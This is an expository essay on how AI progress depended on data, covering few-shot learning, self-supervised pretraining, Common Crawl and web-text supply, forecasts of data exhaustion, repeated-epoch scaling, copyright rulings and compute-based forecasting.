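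A result from one child could have been luck, so *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) used speech recognition to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children and trained separate networks on each child's recordings. All the networks learned to connect words with objects, and what they learned carried over to videos of the other children. Differences between the recordings affected the results more than changes to the network did.

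These are fairly generic networks, without the built-in understanding of physics and psychology that Lake had recommended a decade earlier. They show that a learner without such knowledge can pick up some word meanings from a small part of a child's experience. But the tests mainly cover names of visible things. The networks also receive words already separated and spelled out, whereas a child has to find them in a stream of sound.

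### Learning from a few examples

The title of the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reads like an answer to Marcus. Given a few examples of a new task in the prompt, the model will often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Marcus was right about the systems of 2018, but a pretrained network can now learn a concept from one sentence, and current chatbots have no difficulty with a definition like that of "schmister".

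On this view, pretraining does for a model what childhood does for a person, so the fair comparison begins afterward. In his talk *Bridging the Data Gap Between Children and Large Language Models*, Frank objects that models need billions of words before they can learn new tasks from a prompt, while children show similar abilities after a few million. The BabyLM results support his objection. Charpentier and colleagues found that learning from prompts did not emerge reliably in their small models, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

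Sutskever complained to Patel that even after all this training, models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

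Sutskever suggested that models generalise poorly partly because of how developers choose training data. Developers want good scores on public tests, so they create training tasks that resemble those tests, and the scores then overstate how well the model handles other work. He still considered poor generalisation a fundamental weakness, since a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows much less but would not make the same mistakes.

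### The argument after the proofs of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November, and neither proof was in any training set.

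These results rule out the strongest version of the argument, in which a system that needs enormous amounts of data can only fill in gaps between examples it has seen. Someone could still claim that the systems prove theorems without understanding them, but that claim would have to be based on a separate account of understanding, such as one that requires consciousness, and not on the number of training examples.

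Lake and colleagues had made a more cautious prediction. They doubted that training a fixed network would ever produce the equivalent of what evolution and experience give people, however much data was available, though they thought it was worth trying. The proofs are strong evidence against this doubt in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about whether such a network could learn an unfamiliar video game in a few minutes, which was the original example.

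Chollet's definition of intelligence still holds, because it never used skill as the measure. By his standard, a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis could still be less intelligent than a child if it needed enough training to do so. This position is consistent, but it means forecasters can't use a low score on his measure to predict which problems a system will be unable to solve.

The claim that networks learn less efficiently than people has held up best. This inefficiency matters a lot in practice where examples are scarce or success is hard to check, but little in mathematics, where a computer can check any number of attempts. Sutskever's worry about generalisation also still stands after the proofs. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, "often generalizes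 poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

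## Learning from data without human labels

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens that nobody had labelled. It learned by self-supervised learning, in which the training program hides part of the data and the model predicts it, so the data itself supplies the correct answer. This term has largely replaced "unsupervised learning", which Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* calls misleading because a model gets far more feedback this way than from labels or rewards.

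### One sentence, two ways of hiding a word

Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". In next-word prediction, the model reads "The cat sat on the" and gives every word it knows a probability of coming next, perhaps 0.4 for "floor" and 0.2 for "mat". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual word:

loss = −ln(0.2) = 1.61

If training raises the probability of "mat" to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. In the same sentence, "cat", "sat", "on" and the second "the" are also targets.

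In masked-word prediction, the model is given "The cat ___ on the mat" and can use the words on both sides of the gap. If it assigns the missing word, "sat", a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln(0.6) = 0.51. This extra context comes with fewer training targets. BERT, Google's masked-word model of 2018, predicted only 15% of its tokens, so a passage of 100 tokens provided about 15 targets, while next-word prediction would have provided 99. A next-word model can also generate text by adding one predicted word after another.

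The task that Banko and Brill set in 2001, choosing which of two easily confused words belongs in a sentence, was already masked-word prediction, with two possible answers where BERT has 30,000. Their program could only choose between such words, whereas developers pretrain a network to predict hidden words because of what it learns in the process. For example, learning that glass breaks when dropped helps a network complete "She dropped the glass and it ___".

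### How many labels pretraining saved

Word vectors were the first widely used product of training on unlabelled text. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. These vectors improved results on many tasks, but they filled only the first layer of a network. The other layers started from random values and had to learn from labelled examples how words combine, for instance that "not bad" is praise.

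Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pretrained all the layers of a network. Their method, ULMFiT, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia, then in text from the target task, and only then used labels. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000, and with 100 labelled news articles, it matched one trained on 2,000. The hundredfold reduction in labelled data reported in the abstract holds only for the film reviews, and only when the network was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled ones.

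Pretraining helped less when a task had more labelled examples. Pretraining on Wikipedia cut the error from 10.7% to 5.7% on a task with 5,500 labelled questions, but only from 5.5% to 5.4% on one with 120,000 labelled news articles. An earlier team that fine-tuned a language model in 2015 had needed millions of documents from the task's own field. Howard and Ruder attributed this to poor knowledge of how to train such models, and much of their paper is about keeping a network from forgetting what it learned in pretraining.

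OpenAI's first GPT was a transformer pretrained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues compared it with the same network trained only on the labelled examples. The average score over eight tasks was 74.7 with pretraining and 59.9 without, so the books added about 15 points with no additional labels. On the smallest task, though, GPT did worse than an older system.

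BERT did much better there. The scores below, out of 100, come from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*.

| Task | Labelled examples | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT, 110 million parameters | BERT, 340 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Is a review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
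| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |

The smaller BERT has the same size as GPT and nearly the same design, but it trained on about four times as much text, 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Its lead over GPT may therefore not come from masked words alone. The larger BERT trained on the same text as the smaller one, and its largest gains over the smaller one were on the two tasks with the fewest labels. A bigger network, which takes more compute to train, therefore partly made up for the shortage of labels.

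OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained without labelled examples to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. That equalled or beat three of four existing systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers.

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explain why a model could learn tasks from unlabelled text. Web pages contain questions followed by answers, and English words followed by their French translations, such as "perfume" and "parfum". A model that predicts every word of these pages as well as possible must also predict the answers and translations as well as possible, because they are among the words. Training may never produce such a model. In small preliminary experiments,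 large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples, so avoiding labels takes more text and computation.

### Matching, filling in and captioning pictures

Pictures are harder to turn into a guessing game, because a missing patch has no short list of possible contents. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, avoided the problem with a method called SimCLR. The program makes two altered views of each photograph by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. A network turns each view into a list of numbers, and has to pick out the other view of the same photograph from all the views in the batch:

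loss = −ln( e^(s/τ) ÷ sum of e^(s/τ) over all the other views )

Here s is the similarity between two lists, and the s in the numerator is for the matching pair. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose a batch has two photographs, which give four views. If a view has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 and 0 to the other two, and τ is 0.5, the partner gets a probability of 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. With 4,096 photographs, the network has to identify the partner among 8,191 views.

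The distortions determine what the network learns. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without colour distortion the network can match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. People choose which distortions to use, as they did with the distorted digits of 2010.

To test the network, Chen and colleagues froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output with ImageNet's labels. The classifier reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a standard 50-layer network trained with labels throughout, but SimCLR needed a version of that network four times as wide. At the standard width and after 100 epochs, SimCLR reached 64.5%, while training with labels gave 75% to 77%. SimCLR also gained more from longer training than label-trained networks did. When the team fine-tuned SimCLR on 1% of the labels, about 13 per category, the correct category was among its top five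 predictions for 85.8% of photographs. This was better than AlexNet's result with all the labels, though some of the lead comes from improvements in network design over the eight years between them.

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, returned to hiding part of the input and training a network to predict it. They removed 75% of the patches in each picture, compared with BERT's 15% of tokens, because a network can guess a single missing patch by continuing the colours around it. After this pretraining and fine-tuning with labels, a large transformer reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet using only the competition's photographs. On other tasks, pretraining without labels gave better results than pretraining with them.

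CLIP, an OpenAI model, uses captions that people have already written as labels. Facebook's Flickr networks had predicted separate words from captions, whereas CLIP learns to match each picture to its whole caption, using 400 million pairs from the internet. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for about 500,000 words and phrases and took up to 20,000 pairs for each, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. A user can then sort photographs into new categories without labelled examples, by writing a caption for each category and having CLIP find the closest match to each photograph. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP used this way was much more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than label-trained networks that were equally accurate on ImageNet.

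### Where label-free networks lead

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of nearly 7 billion parameters, without labels or captions, to both match views of an image and fill in missing patches. The scores below come from simple methods applied to the output of frozen networks.

| Test | Best caption-trained network | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object, ImageNet | 89.3 | 88.4 |
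| Naming objects in difficult photographs, ObjectNet | 80.2 | 79.0 |
| Naming plants and animals, iNaturalist 2021 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| Outlining objects, ADE20k | 42.7 | 55.9 |
| Finding pictures of the same artwork, Met | 29.5 | 55.4 |

The best network trained on Google's labelled JFT images reached 89.5% on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet, in a slightly different test. Networks trained on labels or captions were thus slightly better at naming the main object, but DINOv3 was far better at tasks that depend on position and detail. A caption such as "my dog at the beach" does not indicate where the dog ends and the sand begins. DINOv3 also outlined objects better than a network that scored 53.0 after learning partly from a model trained on labelled outlines.

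The advantage carries over to some practical uses. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) found that robot arms controlled using DINOv3 did as well as or better than those using an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet's labels. However, the older network is a weak baseline.

DINOv3 was trained without human labels, but it still benefited from human labelling work. The Meta team started from 17 billion Instagram pictures and used an earlier network to select 1.7 billion that covered many subjects evenly. They added pictures resembling those in existing research collections. One training step in ten used only ImageNet photographs, without their labels, but ImageNet's makers had already paid to have these photographs checked. In shorter training runs, a model trained on this mixture scored 87.0 on plants and animals, compared with 70.1 for one trained on the unselected pictures.

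### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that most learning would be self-supervised. Synced (2019) quotes his 2016 comparison of intelligence to a cake: unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is the cherry. In 2019 he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised".

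The argument for learning without labels is that raw data supplies far more information than labels or rewards. The result of a chess game gives about one bit after dozens of moves. ImageNet's competition labels, at about 10 bits each, contain about 12 million bits in total. When GPT-2's predictions were used to compress Wikipedia text, each byte still took 0.93 bits to encode. At that rate, the model's 40 gigabytes of training text contain about 37 billion bits, some 3,000 times as many as ImageNet's labels. A network with billions of parameters therefore cannot get most of its knowledge from labels or rewards.

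This shows that labels and rewards are too few, but not that the bits in raw data are useful. Most of the information in a photograph of a lawn concerns the exact positions of blades of grass. A label, by contrast, has only 10 bits, but they contain the information someone wanted. OpenAI's *Image GPT* applied GPT-2's design to pictures, predicting them piece by piece, and needed significantly more compute than the best label-free convolutional networks to learn comparably useful features. SimCLR does better partly because it teaches the network to ignore details.

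Chatbot developers have followed LeCun's order, training models first on raw text, then on written answers and then on rewards. The last two stages work with so little information because the model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

### Whether the shortage of labels ended

In its 2018 post on the first GPT, OpenAI wrote that unsupervised learning "removes the bottleneck of explicit human labeling" and suits a world with growing compute and plenty of raw data. This turned out to be right for pretraining, because developers could use text in bulk, either as they found it or after automatic filtering. The next limit was compute. Even the largest GPT-2 had not fully learned its 40 gigabytes of training text, and its predictions for unseen text were still improving when training stopped. The supply of text became a concern only later, once models were large enough to use most of it.

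Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) argued in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* that human annotation remained indispensable. They worked at Scale AI, which sells annotation. They cited earlier studies in which self-supervision had not substantially improved accuracy when a task already had a large labelled dataset, though it made networks more robust to noise and wrong labels. Synthetic images did not remove the need for labels either. In one experiment on street scenes, a network trained on video game images and a third of the real labelled images beat one trained on all the real images alone. Without any real images, the first network's score was more than 20 points lower.

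The view that self-supervision works best alongside full supervision looks dated for pretraining, where DINOv3 now matches or beats pretraining with labels on many tasks, but it still holds for the step after pretraining. DINOv3 can locate objects in photographs as well as any earlier system, but only after a smaller network of 100 million parameters, attached to its output, has been trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures in which people drew boxes around objects. These labels are needed because someone has to decide what counts as an object for the purpose at hand, and the pictures alone don't settle that.

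Self-supervised learning removed the need to label most training data, but developers still need labels to specify what they want from a model. Chatbot developers still pay people to write and rank answers, which suggests that they have not found a full substitute. Testing needs labels too, since every accuracy figure for SimCLR, CLIP and DINOv3 depends on people having labelled the test photographs.

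### Credit for the text and for the chips

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tested GPT without pretraining and, separately, a version that was still pretrained but used an older recurrent network instead of a transformer. The average score fell by 14.8 points without pretraining and by 5.6 points without the transformer. By this measure, pretraining mattered more than the new architecture.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the books from that of the computation, because pretraining requires both. Supporters of the data account can attribute the 14.8 points to the added books, since the labels stayed the same. But pretraining also took a month on eight graphics cards, about 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 180 times the compute used to train AlexNet. OpenAI used that compute on only 5 gigabytes of text, which the model went through 100 times.

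Self-supervised learning also made it more reasonable to forecast AI progress from compute. In 2007, faster chips would not have given Fei-Fei Li the human-checked photographs she needed. By 2019, a developer with ten times the compute could train a larger model on more web text without paying anyone to label it, so the price of chips became a much better guide to what models would be able to do. Because the text cost almost nothing, forecasters could safely ignore it as long as there was more to collect.

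## The web as the supply of training text

People wrote almost all the text in language models' training sets for reasons unrelated to AI, such as answering a stranger's question about a broken printer. One study estimated in 2000 that the web had 2.1 billion pages. About a billion people were online in 2005, and more than five billion are today. Blogs, forums, Wikipedia and social networks let them publish without building a website. Google began scanning library books in 2004 and had scanned more than 40 million by 2019, although copyright keeps most of them from the public.

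Pictures on the web often come with a short description, which website owners add for blind visitors and search engines. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published a list of 5.85 billion pictures with such descriptions, and developers used it to train image generators. LAION took the pictures' addresses from Common Crawl's existing collection of web pages, which is also the largest public source of training text.

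### How Common Crawl copies the web

Gil Elbaz co-founded an advertising company that Google bought in 2003, and worked there until 2007. He came to believe that "the data moat is an incredible advantage that Google has" and worried that it would give the company a monopoly on innovation. In 2007 he founded Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies part of the web about once a month and gives the copies away. By 2013 it offered more than five billion pages, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Free Database of the Entire Web May Spawn the Next Google* (2013).

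Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla Foundation report based partly on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, describes how a crawl works:

1. The crawl starts from a database of known web addresses, which contained about 25 billion in August 2023.
2. A program scores each website by its harmonic centrality. Every other site adds 1/d to the score, where d is the number of links separating the two. A site with 10 others one link away and 100 others two links away scores 10 + 50 = 60.
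3. The program raises the scores of pages that the crawler has never fetched or has not fetched for some time. It then picks the highest-scoring pages up to a fixed limit, taking more pages from sites with higher scores.
4. The crawler requests each page, unless the site's robots.txt file, in which owners tell crawlers where they may go, forbids it. It saves the page's code but usually not its pictures or videos.
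5. Another program extracts the plain text, and Common Crawl puts everything on Amazon's servers for anyone to download. Newly found addresses go into the database for later crawls.

Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text and that a token is about four bytes. By those figures, the crawl contains about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 processed in training, though only a third of the addresses were new. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the whole Common Crawl archive at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens.

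Common Crawl is still a small sample of the web. Its chief engineer told Baack that the frequent claim that it contains the entire web is "absolutely not true". It is also biased towards English, partly because the crawler works from the United States and multilingual sites often send it their English pages.

### From crawls to training sets

Raw crawls are full of menus, error messages, spam and duplicates, so developers filter them before training.

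| Collection | Year | Source | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText (OpenAI) | 2019 | Pages linked from Reddit | 10 billion |
| C4 (Google) | 2019 | One month of Common Crawl | 156 billion |
| The Pile (EleutherAI) | 2020 | 22 sources, including Common Crawl, books, research papers and code | 300 billion |
| RefinedWeb (Technology Innovation Institute) | 2023 | Common Crawl | 5 trillion |
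| FineWeb (Hugging Face) | 2024 | 96 Common Crawl releases | 15 trillion |

OpenAI built WebText, the training set for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three more votes for than against. The voters were in effect judging the quality of web pages, much as Mechanical Turk workers had judged photographs for ImageNet, though the voters were not paid. For C4, Google used simple rules to filter the text, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark.

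Baack found that at least 30 of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on some version of Common Crawl. The BigScience project, which built an open model in 2022, included Common Crawl in its training data partly because leaving it out would have made comparisons with other models unreliable.

Text from Common Crawl's archive made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. It was more than 80% of the text OpenAI collected, but OpenAI used sources it considered better more heavily in training. Common Crawl cites the higher figure as its share of GPT-3's training tokens.

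| Source | Tokens collected | Share of training mix | Average passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Enlarged WebText | 19 billion | 22% | about 3 |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 16% | 2 for the smaller, 0.43 for the larger |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | about 3 |

In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on less than half of the Common Crawl text it had prepared for the model.

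### Was the internet the decisive input?

In "The Only Important Technology Is the Internet" (2025), the AI researcher Kevin Lu argues that the field gives too much credit to inventions such as the transformer and too little to the source of its data. He thinks other architectures could have done a similar job, but without the internet there would have been no comparable data to train them on. The internet covers almost every subject at every level of difficulty, and people keep adding to it because they find it useful. Lu recommends that researchers spend less time on architectures and look for a data source that could do for reinforcement learning what the internet did for next-word prediction.

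The evidence on architectures partly supports Lu. Gundlach and colleagues found that the older LSTM needed 8 to 29 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so even a 29-fold disadvantage would have delayed the field by about two and a half years. The disadvantage grew with scale, though, so the delay could have been longer for large models.

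Replacing the internet would have been much harder. Someone who types 40 words a minute for eight hours every day produces about 7 million words a year. At 0.8 words per token, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would have taken 34,000 typists a year to write, and the 15.6 trillion used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model would have taken 1.8 million. At $30,000 a year each, the typists for GPT-3 would have cost about $1 billion, far more than anyone would have spent on an unproven idea.

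Lu is right that the internet deserves a great deal of credit, if credit is measured by how much losing an input would have set back progress. But losing modern chips would have been just as disastrous, and the internet was not the bottleneck for most of this period. By 2006, Google had counted the words in a trillion-word collection of web text, about four times as much text as GPT-3 later trained on. Much of the text was available more than a decade before anyone had the chips and architecture to train GPT-3 on it. Even AlexNet, in 2012, used only about 1/700,000 of GPT-3's compute.

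### Did the web grow because computing got cheaper?

Forecasts based on compute might still misattribute progress if the web grew independently of chips and happened to keep pace with them. But in its early years, the web clearly depended on the same fall in computing prices. Around 2011, Common Crawl wrote that cheaper storage and bandwidth, and easier processing of large datasets, had made an open copy of the web feasible. Cheap phones and cameras also brought billions of people online. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that internet traffic doubled every year in the early 1990s, a pace comparable to the growth of computing.

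The two trends later separated. Traffic growth had slowed to 24% a year by 2016, and most traffic comes from people watching or reading, not writing. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, although this is hard to measure from outside. The average page gains 2% to 4% more text each year, and the number of internet users grows at a similar rate. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes web data as growing roughly linearly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put its growth at 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. At those rates, web data would grow by about a third in ten years and pretraining compute by a factor of about a million.

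Training sets grew much faster than the web. WebText had about 10 billion tokens in 2019, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on more than 32 trillion in 2026, about 3,200 times as many. At 3% a year, the web grew by only 23% over those seven years. Developers therefore got most of the extra text by using a larger share of what was already online, which they could do because they had more compute to process it.

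This supports the compute-centric forecasts, at least for the quantity of text, because a separate boom in writing does not explain why performance improved with compute. But cheap chips did not guarantee that developers would have enough public text to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each contain on the order of a quadrillion tokens, more than their central estimate for the public web. If the people who wrote on public forums and Wikipedia had stayed inside closed services, chips could have become just as cheap while developers had far less text to train on.

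### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, published the first version of their forecast in 2022 and revised it in 2024. To estimate the text on the public web, they multiply the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text per page:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published central figure is higher, at 510 trillion, because they use a range of values for each input. They estimate the amount of text on the whole web separately, from how much people write on the main online platforms each year.

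| Stock of text | Central estimate, trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Pages indexed by search engines | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Based on filtering experiments, they then assume that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to use. They also assume that training on it repeatedly makes it worth three to five times as much. These adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion in 2028. The full forecast, which also includes limits on compute, gives 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the entire stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers train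 smaller models on more text, as many do to make them cheaper to run, the date comes about a year earlier.

Earlier forecasts of this kind predicted a shortage too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that Villalobos and colleagues originally estimated that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. By the time they revised this estimate, carefully filtered web pages had outperformed hand-picked sources such as books as training data, so far more text counted as usable.

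Estimates of how much text is available depend heavily on what counts as usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the supply of high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and warns that training sets are approaching it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has already processed three times that many, so developers must be repeating text, accepting lower quality or using other sources, including text written by models. But DeepSeek's total is well below the 58 trillion tokens that training sets would reach in 2026 if they had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2024. Leading American developers don't publish their totals, so it is unclear whether growth has slowed or developers are just disclosing less.

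Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages could postpone the limit by about a year and a half. They think developers are unlikely to get much use from these messages, because training on them would gravely violate privacy and the text is split among rival companies.

### How often a model can reread the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on limited amounts of text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They summarised their results in a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

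effective tokens = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh text, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the 2023 results as showing that repeating data does almost no harm for up to four epochs, brings meaningful gains up to about 16, and brings none after 40.

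The formula makes repetition look safer than it is because it assumes that extra epochs never make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that too many epochs made some models worse but, as Kim and colleagues point out, left most of those runs out when fitting the formula. In 2026 experiments by Chai and Xiong, about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Repeated tokens also lost their value sooner than the formula predicts.

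Chai and Xiong also found that bigger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of distinct text is fixed. With one billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This matters for forecasts because the web's supply of text is nearly fixed while models grow. If the pattern holds for much larger models, the multiplier of three to five for repetition is too high. The pattern does not hold when the supply of text grows along with the model, which helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed.

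The value of repeating text also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated mathematical text could largely replace new mathematical text, but that Wikipedia articles lost much of their value after two passes. One possible reason is that mathematical text gives practice in methods that apply elsewhere, while many facts in an encyclopedia appear only once.

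Better training methods can get more out of repeated text, usually by using more compute. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. To discourage memorisation, they used a penalty about 30 times stronger than usual on large parameter values, and their best single models then trained for 8 to 16 epochs. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, combining the two techniques would match the standard method given 5.17 times as much text. That gain equals less than two years of growth in training sets at the historical rate, and the estimate comes from a training set less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3's.

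Diffusion language models may tolerate far more repetition than ordinary next-word models. They learn by filling in randomly hidden words, which differ on each pass over a text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that repeated training reduced their loss by 67%, compared with 48% for next-word models. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained one with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of computer code, and it overtook a next-word model trained under the same conditions. But diffusion models need much more computation before they outperform next-word models. Next-word models get a smaller benefit from random hiding, equivalent to about 1.3 times as much distinct text, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*.

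Developers can therefore make up for some missing text by using more compute to train on the same text repeatedly, but each pass helps less than the last. Muennighoff and colleagues found that computer code can also partly substitute for text. Adding Python programs to the training data could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tests that involved no programming.

### Blocked crawlers, licences and lawsuits

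The stock of text that developers may use can also shrink. Facebook and *The New York Times* use robots.txt to keep Common Crawl away from most or all of their pages, and Baack expected more sites to follow. metehanai's Substack post *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question* reports that the 1,000 most popular websites now block Common Crawl's crawler more often than any other, including OpenAI's. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl had 18% fewer pages than its October 2025 crawl, which had 2.61 billion (*October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025). Common Crawl gives no reason for the drop, and its crawls vary in size, so blocking is only one possible cause.

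So far, obeying these blocks seems to do little harm to model quality. Common Crawl cites a 2025 study in which models trained without the blocked sites learned general knowledge almost as well as models trained with them. Specialised knowledge may be harder to replace, because fewer other sites contain it.

Blocking the crawler also doesn't remove pages already in the archive, since Common Crawl does not alter its files after writing them. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that the archive includes millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge readers. Many of these sites send the whole article and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the full text.

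Some website owners now sell access to their text for training. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year to train on its posts. Five years earlier, OpenAI had used Reddit's links and votes to build WebText without paying. EleutherAI's collection, the Pile, had included a set of pirated books, and after complaints it went offline. Its replacement, the Common Pile, has 8 terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed.

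In the United States, the main legal question is whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, which requires no permission. Two federal judges in California ruled in cases about books in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won because the writers who sued had not shown enough harm to the market for their books, and the judge suggested that others might succeed with better evidence. Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills' *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

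On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct company that had trained a legal search tool on material from Thomson Reuters. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so Mills reads the ruling too broadly in taking it to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), writing for a group of copyright holders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, still expects the reasoning to spread to generative AI cases. The technology industry's CCIA, in *AI and Copyrights* (2026), argues that training is fair use and looks to the pending cases against OpenAI to settle the question. US courts had not settled it as of November 5, 2026, according to Williams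 (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

The Anthropic settlement gives a rough idea of what training text could cost. Anthropic agreed to pay $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. If a book has 100,000 words, that is 2.4 cents per token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 32 trillion tokens would cost about $770 billion at the same rate. Anthropic was settling piracy claims, and most web pages would surely be far cheaper to license than a book. But even at a thousandth of that rate, the tokens would cost $770 million, about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate.

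## Training compute as a stand-in for data in forecasts

Many forecasters count only computation in their models, not the supply of text. Between 2018 and 2020, a blog post, an essay and a set of experiments made training compute the usual measure of AI progress.

### How compute became the measure

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's Law, a doubling every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold. Another version of the post, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, names algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of progress but charts only compute, because it is "unusually quantifiable" while algorithms and data are "difficult to track".

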